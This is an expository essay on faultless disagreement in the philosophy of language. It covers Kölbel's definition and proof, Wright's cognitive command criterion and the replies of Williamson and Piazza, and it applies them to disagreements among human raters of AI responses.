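# Cognitive Command, Faultless Disagreement and Predicates of Personal Taste

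## Disagreements about fact and disagreements about taste

In a faultless disagreement, two people hold contradictory opinions and neither has made a mistake. Philosophers dispute whether any such disagreements exist. The usual candidates are disagreements about food, humour and beauty, which are usually contrasted with disagreements about arithmetic and everyday matters of fact, where somebody has to be wrong. The topic connects the philosophy of language with older questions about objectivity, because an account of what people mean by "tasty" or "funny" also has to explain what, if anything, would make such a claim right.

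Crispin Wright's *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021) begins with two people who agree to leave a 12 percent tip after an Italian dinner but disagree about how much that is. At least one of them must have miscalculated in their head, pressed a wrong key on their phone or used a faulty phone. Wright's other case is sushi, which some people find delicious and others find repellent because of the smell of raw fish. When one diner believes that sushi is delicious and the other believes that it isn't, it is much harder to say what mistake either of them has made.

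People who judge the output of AI systems run into both kinds of disagreement. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the Berlin Wall, says that the Wall opened in 1989, and ends with a joke. Two raters disagree about whether the date is correct and about whether the joke is funny. An encyclopedia will settle the first disagreement in favour of the rater who accepted the date, but it is not clear what either rater could look up to settle the second.

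### Propositions, content and context

Philosophers call what people agree or disagree about a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* entry defines propositions as the things that people believe or doubt, that several people can believe in common, and that are true or false in the first instance. English speakers usually refer to a proposition with a clause beginning with "that". If Thomas said that cats purr, and Charles believes everything Thomas said, then Charles believes the same proposition that Thomas asserted. The negation of the proposition that sushi is delicious is the proposition that it is not the case that sushi is delicious, and nobody can consistently believe both.

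The same sentence can express different propositions when different people say it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry, John and Mary both say "I am hungry". The words have one fixed meaning in English, but John has said that John is hungry and Mary has said that Mary is. Philosophers call the situation in which someone speaks (who, where, when) the context of utterance, and what the speaker says there the content. If John says "I am hungry" and Mary replies "I am not", their sentences look opposed, but their contents are compatible.

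Sometimes the content shifts although no word marks the shift. Smith, in London, sees rain and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, believes that it is raining because he remembers yesterday's forecast, but the sun is out. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so it seems that they cannot believe the same proposition, although "it is raining" mentions no place. "Delicious" might work in a similar way. If "sushi is delicious" means "sushi is delicious to me" when each diner says it, then the two diners are in the position of John and Mary, and they don't disagree about anything. Whether "delicious" works this way is one of the main points in dispute.

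A claim is truth-apt if it can be true or false. The request "Pass the soy sauce" is not truth-apt. Wright sets two undemanding conditions for truth-aptness. First, the sentence must combine grammatically with "if", "not" and the other logical words, and fit into reports of what people believe. Second, speakers must recognise some standards for when to assert, deny or retract it. "Sushi is delicious" easily meets both. It fits into "If sushi is delicious, my sister will want some" and "He believes that sushi is delicious", and a person who found every mouthful disgusting would not be entitled to assert it. Once a sentence meets both conditions, we can also apply the word "true" to it by the ordinary rule that "Sushi is delicious" is true if and only if sushi is delicious.

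A subject matter that meets only these conditions is minimally truth-apt. People can assert, deny and reason with its claims and call them true, but this does not settle whether the claims represent facts. So the fact that people say "That's true, it is delicious" does not show that the fish is delicious independently of anyone's taste.

### Kölbel's definition

The term "faultless disagreement" first appears in print, as far as Wright has been able to discover, in a paper that Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gave to the Aristotelian Society in London in November 2003. His definition has two clauses. There is a faultless disagreement when there are two thinkers, A and B, and a proposition p, such that

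(a) A believes p, and B believes not-p;

(b) neither A nor B has made a mistake.

Clause (a) excludes John and Mary, because there is no single proposition they disagree about. It also excludes a dinner guest who has never tried sushi and has no view, because failing to believe that sushi is delicious is different from believing that it isn't. The diners with the bill fail clause (b) but satisfy clause (a), since one believes that the tip is $9.60 and the other, who thinks it is $8.60, is committed to believing that it is not $9.60.

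Kölbel thinks that most people have a "healthy pre-theoretical intuition" that some disagreements satisfy both clauses. In his main example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both have seen plenty of each painter's work and thought about it enough. Kölbel suggests that each may then hold exactly the view she ought to hold, so that it would be a mistake for either to change her mind. This is more than clause (b) requires, since a person can hold a view without error even if she could also drop it without error. Kölbel's other pair, Bob and Paul, disagree about whether the actress Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, also an actress. They have both watched the films, and there may be nothing either could learn that ought to change his verdict.

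Besides beauty and food, Kölbel lists moral value, probability and the justification of beliefs as candidates for faultless disagreement. In his example about probability, Rob believes that Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark believes that this is false. They have shared all their evidence and each has updated his probabilities correctly, but they started from different ones. Someone who takes probabilities to be personal degrees of confidence will hold that neither man has made a mistake. The example will not persuade anyone who thinks that a body of evidence fixes a single correct probability, so a reader's verdict will depend more on their theory of probability than on any intuition about Rob and Mark.

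He also cautions that although disagreements about taste can be faultless, not all of them need be. Suppose Bob believes that Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. His view then rests on an error, which a photograph or a conversation with Paul may correct. The same is true of a rater who calls a joke unfunny because he skimmed it and missed the pun. So the fact that a dispute is about taste does not show that it is faultless.

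### Two ways of being at fault

The word "mistake" in clause (b) covers two kinds of fault, which Wright distinguishes. A procedural fault (he calls it "cognitive-procedural") is a flaw in how someone formed an opinion, such as relying on poor evidence, misjudging good evidence, or trusting bad eyesight or an unreliable memory. Bob's lapse about Mai Zetterling is an example. An alethic fault, from the Greek word for truth, is a wrong answer, however carefully one reached it.

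A lucky person can commit a procedural fault without an alethic one. Wright's example is Mr. Magoo, the short-sighted cartoon character, who steps into the road believing that there is no traffic. He can hardly see the crossing, but his belief happens to be true. In another of Wright's cases, a man mistakes the sudden onset of tinnitus for the kettle whistling, and by coincidence the kettle is whistling. Two slips in a calculation can also cancel out. A diner working out a 12 percent tip on $80 might take 10 percent to be $9 and 2 percent to be 60 cents, and still get the correct total of $9.60.

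Bad luck can produce alethic fault without procedural fault. A traveller reads a timetable that has been right every day for years and believes that the noon train will leave on time, but a tree has just fallen on the line. Her belief is false, though she made no mistake in reasoning. Wright notes that this cannot happen where a mechanical method settles the question, as it does with the restaurant bill. Multiplying the right figures correctly gives the right product, so a wrong answer must come from a mistake in the working or the figures. The tip is a clean example because at least one diner must have got the answer wrong, and must have made a mistake in reaching it.

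Wright counts a disagreement as faultless only if both parties are free of both kinds of fault. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* likewise reserves the term for disagreements between people who have made no error at all. This strictness matters because a disagreement can be free of carelessness without being puzzling. Suppose a second traveller has heard an announcement that the noon train is cancelled. The two travellers disagree and neither has been careless, but the first is wrong. Such disagreements are common. It would be puzzling if the travellers contradicted each other and neither was wrong.

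### Opinions and guesses

People might say "your guess is as good as mine" when they disagree about how many coins are in a jar that nobody has counted. The jar holds a definite number, so at least one of them is wrong, but they are on an equal footing because neither has any special information about it. "Your opinion is as good as mine" suits a disagreement about whether sushi is tasty. According to Wright, people who say this mean that there is no fact of the matter to be wrong about, rather than that the facts are hidden.

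Kölbel observes that when two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that at least one of them is wrong and that they should look again if they care about the answer. They don't assume this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Someone who guesses that there are 250 coins and learns that an equally well-placed person guessed 400 has some reason to trust her own guess less. But Wright argues that if the disagreement about sardines is faultless, merely learning of it gives neither person a reason to be less confident.

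Both philosophers present this as how people ordinarily think. Wright calls it the "Folk View" but does not claim that it is universal or even the majority view. He cites psychological work by Goodwin and Darley that found a strong tendency to treat moral questions as objective, and a 2018 paper by Jeremy Wyatt that gathers similar findings about taste. How widely ordinary speakers hold the Folk View is a question for experiment, and a philosopher's sense of what "we" say about taste is weak evidence on it.

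### Raters, labels and rubrics

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a rater, or annotator, as a person who provides labels for examples. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Google PAIR, which publishes guidance on designing AI products, offers "sneakers" as a label for a photograph and "hilly" as a label for a running route. A fit runner and an unfit one could disagree about whether a route is hilly. Developers train models on labels and test models against them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask people to rate a model's responses and adjust the model based on the ratings.

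Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide annotation into labelling, evaluation and production. Labelling means identifying or categorising something, such as a plant's species in a picture. Evaluation means judging an item, either against a rubric or by preference, as when a rater picks the better of two AI responses. Production means making new data, such as a caption for a video. They place these tasks on a range from fairly objective to "extremely subjective", and their example at the subjective end is working out what a speaker in a video intended. That example does not fit Wright's distinction well. A speaker normally intends something, so two annotators who disagree about what it was seem closer to the people guessing at the jar than to the diners arguing over sushi. In writing about annotation, "subjective" can mean either that an answer is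 hard to establish or that it depends on the person judging.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the rubric for a prompt x as a set R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}, in which each criterion covers one dimension, such as correctness, completeness, clarity or safety. In *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework in which language models do the scoring, a criterion can be marked "met" or "unmet" and can carry a positive or negative weight in the total. A rubric for the Berlin Wall answer might contain "gives the correct year" and "the closing joke is funny". A rater would mark each "met" or "unmet", so a disagreement about the year would look the same in the scores as a disagreement about the joke.

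*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreements among raters into two kinds. Some come from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and should be handled by correcting the mistake or improving the instructions. Others arise because the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and these are worth recording and studying. The proposal is sensible, but its two kinds don't correspond exactly to disagreements that involve fault and disagreements that don't. An inattentive rater is procedurally at fault. But if an instruction is unclear, one rater may take "funny" to mean funny to her while another takes it to mean funny to most users. They may then have answered different questions, in which case they don't disagree at all. Raters who draw on their own beliefs can also be at fault, as when they are wrong about history.

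A rule for handling these cases requires answers to several questions. The first is whether a disagreement can be faultless. Wright and Kölbel both set out a short proof that none can, so anyone who believes in faultless disagreement has to find something wrong with the proof or with what people take it to show. The second is how to tell matters of fact from matters of taste. Wright's test is cognitive command, which a subject matter has when one can know a priori, without investigating particular cases, that disagreement about it involves a cognitive shortcoming, some stated exceptions aside. Semanticists also disagree about whether words such as "tasty" and "fun", which they call predicates of personal taste, describe the thing itself, describe the speaker's reaction to it, voice a liking, or express something whose truth varies from person to person. The remaining questions are what ordinary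 speakers think when they hear two people argue about sushi, and when opposite labels from two raters of an AI answer show that one of them has made a mistake.

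## Wright's cognitive command criterion

Wright set out cognitive command in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), where he tried to work out what is at issue in debates over whether morals, humour or mathematics are objective. A realist about a subject thinks that its claims are made true or false by facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them, and an anti-realist denies this. Someone can be a realist about physics and an anti-realist about humour.

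### Why Wright wanted another test

Anti-realists about morals have traditionally argued in one of two ways. Expressivists hold that "Lying is wrong" looks like a statement but only expresses disapproval, so it is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that it is a statement but a false one, because nothing has the property of being wrong. Wright's minimalism about truth makes both positions hard to maintain. Moral sentences meet his two conditions for truth-aptness, and if the standards for using them ever entitle someone to say that a lie was wrong, she is also entitled to say that this claim is true.

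A claim needs little to be true in this sense. Barton, in *Warrant and Objectivity*, lists the platitudes that Wright uses to characterise this kind of truth. To assert something is to present it as true. Anything that can be true has a negation that can also be true. To be true is to correspond to the facts. A claim can be justified without being true, and true without being justified. Wright means very little by correspondence to the facts, so including it does not concede realism. "The sketch was funny" corresponds to the facts if the sketch was funny. Realists and anti-realists can both accept that and still disagree about whether humour is objective.

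So realists and anti-realists need something else to disagree about. Wright suggests that truth can consist in different things in different subjects, although the word "true" has only one meaning. He compares truth to identity in "Realism, Pure and Simple?", his reply to Timothy Williamson (in Moser, Ingram and colleagues, 1994, *Critical notices*). "Same" has one meaning for both numbers and people, but what makes two numbers the same is different from what makes the child in an old photograph the same person as the man holding it. Philosophers can then ask, subject by subject, whether truth has any of the further features that a realist would hope to find. Besides cognitive command, Wright asks whether truths about the subject can lie beyond all possible evidence, whether the best-placed judges detect the facts or help to determine them (the "Euthyphro contrast", after a dialogue by Plato),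 and how much the facts explain apart from our beliefs about them (their "width of cosmological role").

The criterion appeals to disagreement because of what representation involves. According to Barton, Wright illustrates this with photography. If two cameras photograph the same unchanging scene from the same spot and the pictures don't match, something was wrong with one of the cameras or the conditions of its use. If opinions about a subject represent facts in the way that photographs do, contradictory opinions need the same sort of explanation. In a passage that Piazza (2005) quotes in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, Wright describes the aim of such opinions as "to produce mirrors, in thought or language", of how things stand. Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, makes the point without these comparisons. If two people disagree about a real fact that both are able to find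 out, at least one of them has not used that ability properly.

### The definition

Barton quotes Wright's definition from pages 92 and 93 of *Truth and Objectivity*. A subject has cognitive command if and only if it is a priori that differences of opinion in it can be satisfactorily explained only in terms of "divergent input", "unsuitable conditions" or "malfunction".

"Divergent input" means that the two people have different information. For example, one traveller has read the timetable and the other has heard the announcement that the noon train is cancelled. Wright describes people in the first traveller's position as "guilty of ignorance or error", depending on what is wrong with their information. The first traveller did nothing careless, so a cognitive shortcoming, as Wright uses the phrase, need not be blameworthy.

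"Unsuitable conditions" make people inattentive or distracted, so that they overlook something or reason badly. A diner who works out the tip while watching football on the restaurant's television may drop a digit.

Wright's own examples of "malfunction" are prejudice and dogma, though the word sounds mechanical. A supporter who has seen the same replay as everyone else and still insists that the ball crossed the line is giving too little weight to evidence he doesn't like.

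Barton applies the definition to a jury in which one juror nodded off during the evidence, another misunderstands the legal phrase "malice aforethought", and another is prejudiced. The sleeper missed information, and the prejudiced juror's fault counts as malfunction. The juror who misunderstands the phrase doesn't fit neatly under any of Wright's headings. He may not even disagree with the others, since the proposition he rejects may not be the one they accept. Barton treats misunderstandings of language as something else to rule out before saying that two people disagree without any shortcoming.

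The a priori requirement is strict. If every argument in a certain restaurant about whether the soup was tasty turned out to come from a mix-up over the bowls, talk about what is tasty still wouldn't have cognitive command on that basis, because we would have had to investigate the cases to find this out. A subject passes only if someone who understands its claims can tell in advance that any disagreement will have an explanation of this kind.

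### The exceptions

A fuller version of the criterion, near page 144 of the book, allows for some disagreements that involve no shortcoming but don't count against the subject. According to Piazza, these disagreements arise from vagueness in the disputed statement, vagueness in the standards for accepting it, or variation in people's personal thresholds of evidence. Two people may disagree about whether a man of middling height is tall because "tall" is vague. Two historians may disagree about whether the Duke was in Paris in May, even though the claim is precise enough, because the standards for relying on a single witness are vague. One careful person may want more evidence than another before believing a claim.

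The last excuse can determine whether a whole subject has cognitive command. Barton supposes that the court has woken the sleeping juror, explained the legal phrase and removed the prejudiced juror. He finds it plausible that the remaining jurors could still disagree, and concludes that verdicts of guilt lack cognitive command. His conclusion follows from the definition on pages 92 and 93, but not from the fuller version. The jurors may disagree just because one needs more convincing than another before she calls a charge proved, and Wright excuses that kind of disagreement.

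Wright uses this excuse similarly in answering Terence Horgan, who pointed out that scientists may agree about what the evidence is and still disagree about which theory it supports on balance. Wright replies that the criterion already allows for variation in personal thresholds. But a difference in thresholds best explains why one person believes a theory while another suspends judgement. If one scientist believes the theory and another believes it is false, they must differ in how they weigh the evidence, not only in how much they require. Wright treats both differences as covered by the allowance. That protects the objectivity of science, but it also exempts more disagreements from the test, and a realist about taste could ask for the same exemption.

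### Arithmetic, colour, comedy and height

Anyone who understands multiplication can know in advance that if two diners calculate different tips, the cause must be a wrong figure, a slip in the working or a faulty phone. The exceptions don't apply, since neither answer is vague. Simple arithmetic therefore meets the criterion, but it is less clear that all of mathematics does. Suppose two mathematicians disagree about a conjecture that nobody could ever prove or refute. A realist will say that one of them is wrong anyway, and Wright counts the limits of our powers as a shortcoming, so for the realist mathematics still meets the criterion. Someone who thinks mathematical truth is just provability can't say that one of them must be wrong.

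Suppose two people look at a ripe tomato, and one says it is red while the other says it is green. One of them may be colour-blind or may be looking at it under a green lamp. To know a priori that there is some such explanation, we would need a principle connecting colour with how things look. Barton quotes one from Wilfrid Sellars, who held it to be a necessary truth that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to standard observers under standard conditions. If that is part of what "red" means, and standard observers agree with one another, then a dispute about a clearly coloured tomato always involves a non-standard observer or condition. Colour therefore meets Wright's criterion, but only if we accept Sellars's principle.

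Williamson doubts that anybody can know such things a priori. He asks how someone in the Stone Age could have refuted, by reflection alone, the idea that colour is as basic a property of things as shape. On his view, we needed science to find out which human responses track real features of the world, and the same would go for laughter. Wright answers that if we are to rely on science to find out which properties are real, we must first decide whether scientific claims are themselves objective, and we can't leave that to science. This is a fair point about science, but it doesn't show that we can settle the status of colour or humour by reflection. Wright allows that a full answer to Williamson would take much more argument.

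Comedy is Wright's stock example of a subject that fails to exert cognitive command. Two friends watch a sketch together, both sober and catching every reference, and she finds it funny while he doesn't. Her amusement and his boredom might count as different input, but they can tell each other how they reacted and still disagree. Perhaps one of them did miss something, but the meaning of "funny" doesn't guarantee it.

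Two attentive people read the same tape measure correctly but disagree about whether a man of 178 centimetres is tall for an adult man. Without the exception for vagueness, this single dispute would be enough to make talk about tallness fail the cognitive command criterion. With the exception it passes, because the man is a borderline case, and in a dispute about a man of 150 or 210 centimetres somebody would still have made a mistake. "Funny" is vague too, but the exception doesn't cover every dispute about comedy, because people also disagree about jokes that neither of them finds borderline. One person may think a joke was the best of the evening while the other thinks it wasn't funny at all.

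### What follows when a subject fails

Cognitive command is a property of whole areas of discourse, so we cannot tell from it who is at fault in a particular disagreement. Comedy lacks cognitive command, but a friend who disagrees with us about a joke because he was fetching a beer during the set-up has still missed something. If an area has cognitive command, we know that at least one of two people who disagree has a cognitive shortcoming, but not which.

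A subject lacks cognitive command when it is not a priori that every disagreement, exceptions aside, involves a shortcoming, even if every one of them does. Nobody can know a priori that every swan is white, but that doesn't show that any swan is black. In the same way, comedy's lack of cognitive command doesn't show that any dispute about a joke is free of shortcomings, so it does not by itself supply an example of what Kölbel calls faultless disagreement.

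### Whether every subject passes

Wright foresaw an opponent, the "trivialising theorist", who accepts the test but counts the sense of humour as a cognitive faculty like eyesight. On this view, someone who doesn't laugh at a joke has a malfunctioning sense of humour, and someone who dislikes sushi has a malfunctioning palate. Every subject would then pass the test, so it could not distinguish one from another.

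The obvious defence is to define "cognitive" so that it covers eyesight and excludes the sense of humour. Wright thinks this would be very hard. He also suspects it would be circular, because to decide whether a faculty is cognitive we would first have to decide whether the opinions it produces are factual, which is what the test was for. So he puts the burden on his opponent. Disputes about comedy often don't concern anything beyond all evidence, don't rest on inference, and don't depend on a disagreement about something else. Anyone who says that such a dispute must involve a cognitive shortcoming has to believe in a special faculty that detects funniness directly. They must then explain how the faculty works, and this account has to be part of the best explanation of why people who haven't conferred so often laugh at the same things.

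Mark Sainsbury, whose objection Wright reports, doesn't think the opponent has to show so much. Suppose a faculty is just an inner state that makes a person respond in a regular way to a certain range of things. Then each friend, by disagreeing, has to regard the other as mistaken, and so regard the other's faculty as working imperfectly. We also often count a faculty as cognitive without knowing how it works. For example, chicken-sexers sort chicks into male and female though they may not know what cues they are using, and some wine-tasters can tell which region a wine comes from.

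Wright replies that we trust these people because we can check their judgements by ordinary means, such as waiting for the chick to grow up or reading the label on the bottle. The sense of humour could have the same status only if we could detect funniness other than by being amused. This seems right as an answer to the examples, since it's hard to think of a way to show that somebody laughs at the wrong things, apart from comparing him with other people who laugh.

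The reply is limited because Wright assumes that some abilities, such as ordinary perception, are clearly cognitive without saying what makes them so. And if nobody has explained how we detect funniness, then nobody has shown that comedy has cognitive command, though comedy may still have it. Wright's reply to Williamson addresses this by making anti-realism the default. He thinks we should assume only that a subject is minimally truth-apt until someone shows that it is more than that. This policy is reasonable, but it makes the verdict on comedy provisional.

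### Williamson on rhubarb

Williamson objects, without relying on a theory of faculties, that every subject with truth-apt claims has cognitive command. Suppose he thinks rhubarb is disgusting and you think it is delicious. If both opinions were true, rhubarb would be both disgusting and delicious, which he takes to be impossible. So they are not both true. We know this a priori, and it seems fair to call an untrue opinion a cognitive shortcoming. The same reasoning works for any other such subject. Williamson concludes that Wright needs a more refined notion of cognitive shortcoming than his book provides. Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek argued in 1996 for a related conclusion about subjects in which every truth is knowable.

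Wright first replies that the inference from "the two opinions are not both true" to "at least one of them is untrue" holds only if each opinion is definitely true or definitely untrue. Someone who suspects that there is no fact of the matter about rhubarb won't grant that. He then considers a shade on the border between red and purple. The standards for using "purple" permit me to call the shade purple and permit you to deny it, but require neither verdict. If I may call it purple, I may also hold that you are wrong to deny it. But nothing requires everybody to hold that one of us is wrong, and cognitive command does require that. Wright thinks the dispute about rhubarb has a similar structure. Williamson would not accept the comparison as it stands, because he thinks that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know, and so that one of us is wrong about the shade.

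This reply blocks the argument, but it prevents Wright from saying that neither party is wrong. If I'm right that the shade is purple, then you are wrong, so anyone who says that nobody is wrong has to reject my opinion and, by the same reasoning, yours. Wright accepts this and admits that he was not always careful enough about it in his book. When a subject lacks cognitive command, we may decline to say that somebody has come short, but we may not say that nobody has. Most people who say "it's a matter of taste" make the stronger claim that neither diner has made a mistake, which Kölbel's definition also requires. Wright has since changed his account of such disputes.

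His other reply is about what counts as a cognitive shortcoming. Suppose two scientists reach rival theories, each by good scientific method. A realist who thinks one theory misrepresents the facts has to say that being wrong (an alethic fault) is itself a cognitive shortcoming, even without a procedural fault. But nobody supposes that the truth about whether rhubarb is disgusting might be hidden from us for good. If such truths are always within our reach, a person who is wrong about rhubarb must also have formed her opinion in a faulty way. She might have had a heavy cold, for example. Somebody else could in principle discover this, and would then have a reason to distrust her opinion without having any view of his own about rhubarb. The realist about rhubarb therefore has to claim that every such dispute involves a fault that could be discovered in this way.

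This is the better of the two replies, because it tells us what to look for and gives Williamson the more substantial notion of shortcoming that he asked for. The drawback is that what counts as a shortcoming now differs between theoretical physics and matters of taste. A realist could exploit this by insisting that there are hidden truths about flavour too, so that merely being wrong would again count as a shortcoming. He would then have to believe that rhubarb could be disgusting even if nobody could ever find out by eating it.

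### Superassertibility and Piazza's argument

Piazza attacks the test from another direction, by way of a notion that Wright uses to explain what truth might be in subjects such as comedy. A claim is superassertible if someone has, or could have, a warrant for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. Barton puts this in symbols. Let i and k stand for states of information, let Wₖ[P] mean that state k warrants asserting P, and let i ≥ k mean that i is an improvement on k. Then

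SA[P] = (∃k)(Wₖ[P] & (∀i)(i ≥ k → Wᵢ[P]))

In words, some state of information warrants P, and every improvement on that state warrants it as well.

Ordinary warrant is easier to gain and to lose than superassertibility. The traveller with the timetable had a warrant to say that the noon train would leave on time, but a phone call to the station would have defeated it. Philip Pettit objected that hardly anything is superassertible, because however many tosses suggest that a coin is fair, a freak run of heads could always follow. Wright answers that the mere possibility of such a run is not enough. The claim is superassertible if some series of tosses supports it and further tosses, however many, would not in fact overturn that support. He argues that where every truth is knowable, superassertibility satisfies the platitudes about truth, so truth in those subjects may be nothing more than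 superassertibility.

Piazza considers two people, A and B, who disagree about the moral worth of an action, and assumes that moral truth is superassertibility. On the view he is working with, the meaning of a moral sentence depends on the standards for asserting it. If A and B both understand the sentence, they both know which circumstances warrant it. When they disagree about whether it is true, they disagree about whether it is superassertible. But a warrant for asserting a claim is also a warrant for regarding it as superassertible, so Piazza infers that they must ultimately disagree about whether the evidence warrants the claim. Two people who know the standards and have the evidence right can't disagree about that, so either A or B doesn't understand the sentence or has missed or misread some evidence.

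The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to morals. If it works, every subject in which truth is superassertibility has cognitive command. Realism already holds for subjects in which truth can outrun all evidence. Realism would then hold for every subject, including comedy, and the test could not distinguish subjects that call for realism from those that don't.

The step from shared standards to a shared verdict is doubtful, because standards can permit more than one verdict. Two people may understand "purple" perfectly, see the shade equally well, agree that the standards permit either answer, and still give different answers. Wright wrote both of his replies before Piazza's paper appeared, but the idea of a permissible verdict in the 1994 reply answers this part of the paper. Piazza says that genuine assertion needs standards that produce "highly converging reactions" to the same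 evidence, and such reactions need not always coincide.

The argument also contains a logical slip. In a footnote, Piazza claims that it avoids Wright's objection to Shapiro and Taschek, which concerns a rule of classical logic. But refuting the supposition that A and B are both innocent of any shortcoming shows only that they are not both innocent. Piazza instead writes that neither is innocent, which is stronger, and derives from it that A has come short or B has. Deriving that conclusion from "not both innocent" alone requires classical logic, which is the same gap that Wright found in the argument about rhubarb.

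Piazza also asks whether A and B could mean the same thing by "good" and differ only in their standards of appraisal. Someone who calls an act both bad and our duty seems not to understand the words, whereas someone who denies that giving to charity is good may understand them well and just have different values. To explain the difference, Piazza borrows Wright's distinction between criteria, which support a claim because of what it means, and symptoms, which experience shows to accompany its truth. Whether something is a symptom is a factual question, so if two people disagree about it, at least one is mistaken. Piazza is right about symptoms, but standards of appraisal don't look much like them. A person who cares more about timing than about wordplay isn't predicting which jokes will turn out to be funny. So this distinction doesn't help Wright, but another might.

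Piazza's case is stronger for comedy. In *Truth and Objectivity* Wright ties the standards for "funny" to a shared sense of humour. If a sketch amuses me, I have reason to call it funny because I expect it to amuse people like me, and their silence counts against my claim. Piazza argues that this leaves no room for blameless disagreement. If A and B share a sense of humour, one of them is out of step with it and has probably missed something. If they don't, each is only reporting their own amusement and they aren't contradicting each other. Wright could reply that a single unamused friend is too little to count against anyone, but this doesn't help when half the audience laughs and half doesn't. By his rule both halves seem to have a reason to withdraw, and anyone who persists is at fault. This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 view that merely learning of a faultless disagreement gives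 neither person a reason to be less confident. Wright must either accept that a divided audience contains no blameless opinions or give some other account of what makes it right or wrong to call a joke funny.

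## The proof that no disagreement is faultless, and the replies to it

Kölbel believes that some disagreements are faultless, but he begins with a proof that none are. It rests on two premises. The first is a schema, from which we get a particular claim by putting a sentence in place of "p":

(ES) It is true that p if and only if p.

For example, it is true that sushi is delicious if and only if sushi is delicious. The second premise is about belief:

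(T) It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.

Kölbel takes (T) to mean that we always have a reason not to believe something untrue, although other reasons can outweigh that one. A patient who is not going to recover may feel better if she believes she will, but she still has a reason not to believe it, because it is untrue.

### Kölbel's proof

The proof uses two consequences of (ES):

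(ES1) If p, then it is not true that not-p.

(ES2) If not-p, then it is not true that p.

(ES2) holds because, by (ES), it is true that p only if p. (ES1) holds because, by (ES) with "not-p" in place of "p", it is true that not-p only if not-p.

Now let p be the proposition that sushi is delicious, and let A and B be the two diners. Kölbel's proof, which he labels A1, goes as follows:

1. A believes that p. (Assumption)
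2. B believes that not-p. (Assumption)
3. Suppose that p.
4. Then it is not true that not-p. (From 3, by ES1)
5. So B has made a mistake. (From 2 and 4, by T)
6. Suppose instead that not-p.
7. Then it is not true that p. (From 6, by ES2)
8. So A has made a mistake. (From 1 and 7, by T)
9. Therefore either A or B has made a mistake. (From 3 to 8)

We can know that line 9 is true without knowing whether sushi is delicious, because somebody has made a mistake either way. The proof would work for any other proposition too, so if it is sound, no disagreement is faultless.

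Some philosophers accept the proof and deny that the diners contradict each other. Contextualists, for instance, think that each diner is talking about his or her own tastes. Expressivists might reject (ES) for matters of taste, because they think that "sushi is delicious" voices a liking and so is neither true nor false. Kölbel argues that this doesn't make room for faultless disagreement. On the simple expressivism of the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, value judgements have no logical relations to one another, so the diners don't disagree at all. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn want to allow for disagreement and reasoning about values. But then they will surely accept a principle that doesn't mention truth:

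(T*) If not-p, then it is a mistake to believe that p.

This is enough to repeat the proof. If sushi is delicious, B is mistaken in believing that it isn't, and if it isn't delicious, A is mistaken in believing that it is. So no longer calling taste claims true or false doesn't block the proof unless we also stop treating them as contradicting each other.

### The Simple Deduction

The step to line 9 assumes that either sushi is delicious or it isn't. Someone who thinks that there is no fact of the matter may not grant this. But another version of the proof doesn't need the assumption. Wright calls it the Simple Deduction, and Kölbel gives almost the same argument as A2. It works by reductio ad absurdum, which means that we assume the disagreement is faultless and derive a contradiction:

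1. A believes that p. (Assumption)
2. B believes that not-p. (Assumption)
3. The disagreement is faultless, so neither of them is mistaken. (Assumption for the reductio)
4. Suppose that p.
5. Then B has made a mistake. (From 2 and 4)
6. This contradicts 3, so not-p.
7. Then A has made a mistake. (From 1 and 6)
8. This also contradicts 3, so it is not the case that neither A nor B has made a mistake.

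Line 6 seems to settle the dispute in B's favour, but it depends on the assumption that the disagreement is faultless, which line 8 rejects. Wright points out that the argument does not use bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. It requires only a truth-apt proposition that people can believe, suppose and negate, and a word "not" that obeys its basic rules.

Wright credits the reasoning to Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek, who used it in 1996 to object to the idea that a subject matter could lack cognitive command. The Simple Deduction is a priori and applies to every subject matter, so if believing an untruth is a cognitive shortcoming, comedy seems to have cognitive command just as arithmetic does. Williamson's argument about rhubarb led to the same conclusion.

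### False beliefs without shortcomings

A realist about taste can accept that one of the diners is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which. Kölbel objects that this does not explain why people treat a disagreement about sardines differently from one about how many people are in a room.

In *Truth and Objectivity* Wright accepted both of Kölbel's premises and tried to explain the difference by arguing that believing an untruth need not be a cognitive shortcoming. One diner has a false belief, but both may have tasted the fish properly, paid attention and reasoned well. In disputes about arithmetic, by contrast, somebody must also have gone wrong in reaching the answer. On this view the diners' disagreement does not meet clause (b) of Kölbel's definition, which requires that neither has made any mistake. It is faultless only in the sense that neither has formed an opinion badly.

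Kölbel finds it puzzling that one of the diners could have arrived at a falsehood if both used the right method flawlessly and had all the relevant evidence. If the evidence didn't settle the matter, a flawless thinker should not have formed a view. Kölbel doesn't assume that we can detect every fact, only that a flawless method never leads us to a false belief. That seems too strong in general, because a good scientist can use the best available methods and still end up with a false theory. It is much more plausible for taste. We can explain how the evidence might mislead a physicist, for example because the decisive particles are too small to observe, but we have no comparable explanation for someone who has eaten the sushi.

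The reply faces a further difficulty if we also accept that truths of this kind are knowable:

(EC) If it is true that p, then it is feasible to know that p.

If sushi is delicious, then it is feasible to know that it is, and B believes the opposite of something he could have known. If it isn't delicious, then it is feasible to know that too, and A believes the opposite. In either case, one diner has a cognitive shortcoming as well as a false belief. Wright counts a lack of available information as a shortcoming, so the mistaken diner need not have been careless, and (EC) guarantees that there was something to find out. According to Kölbel, Shapiro and Taschek put their objection in this form.

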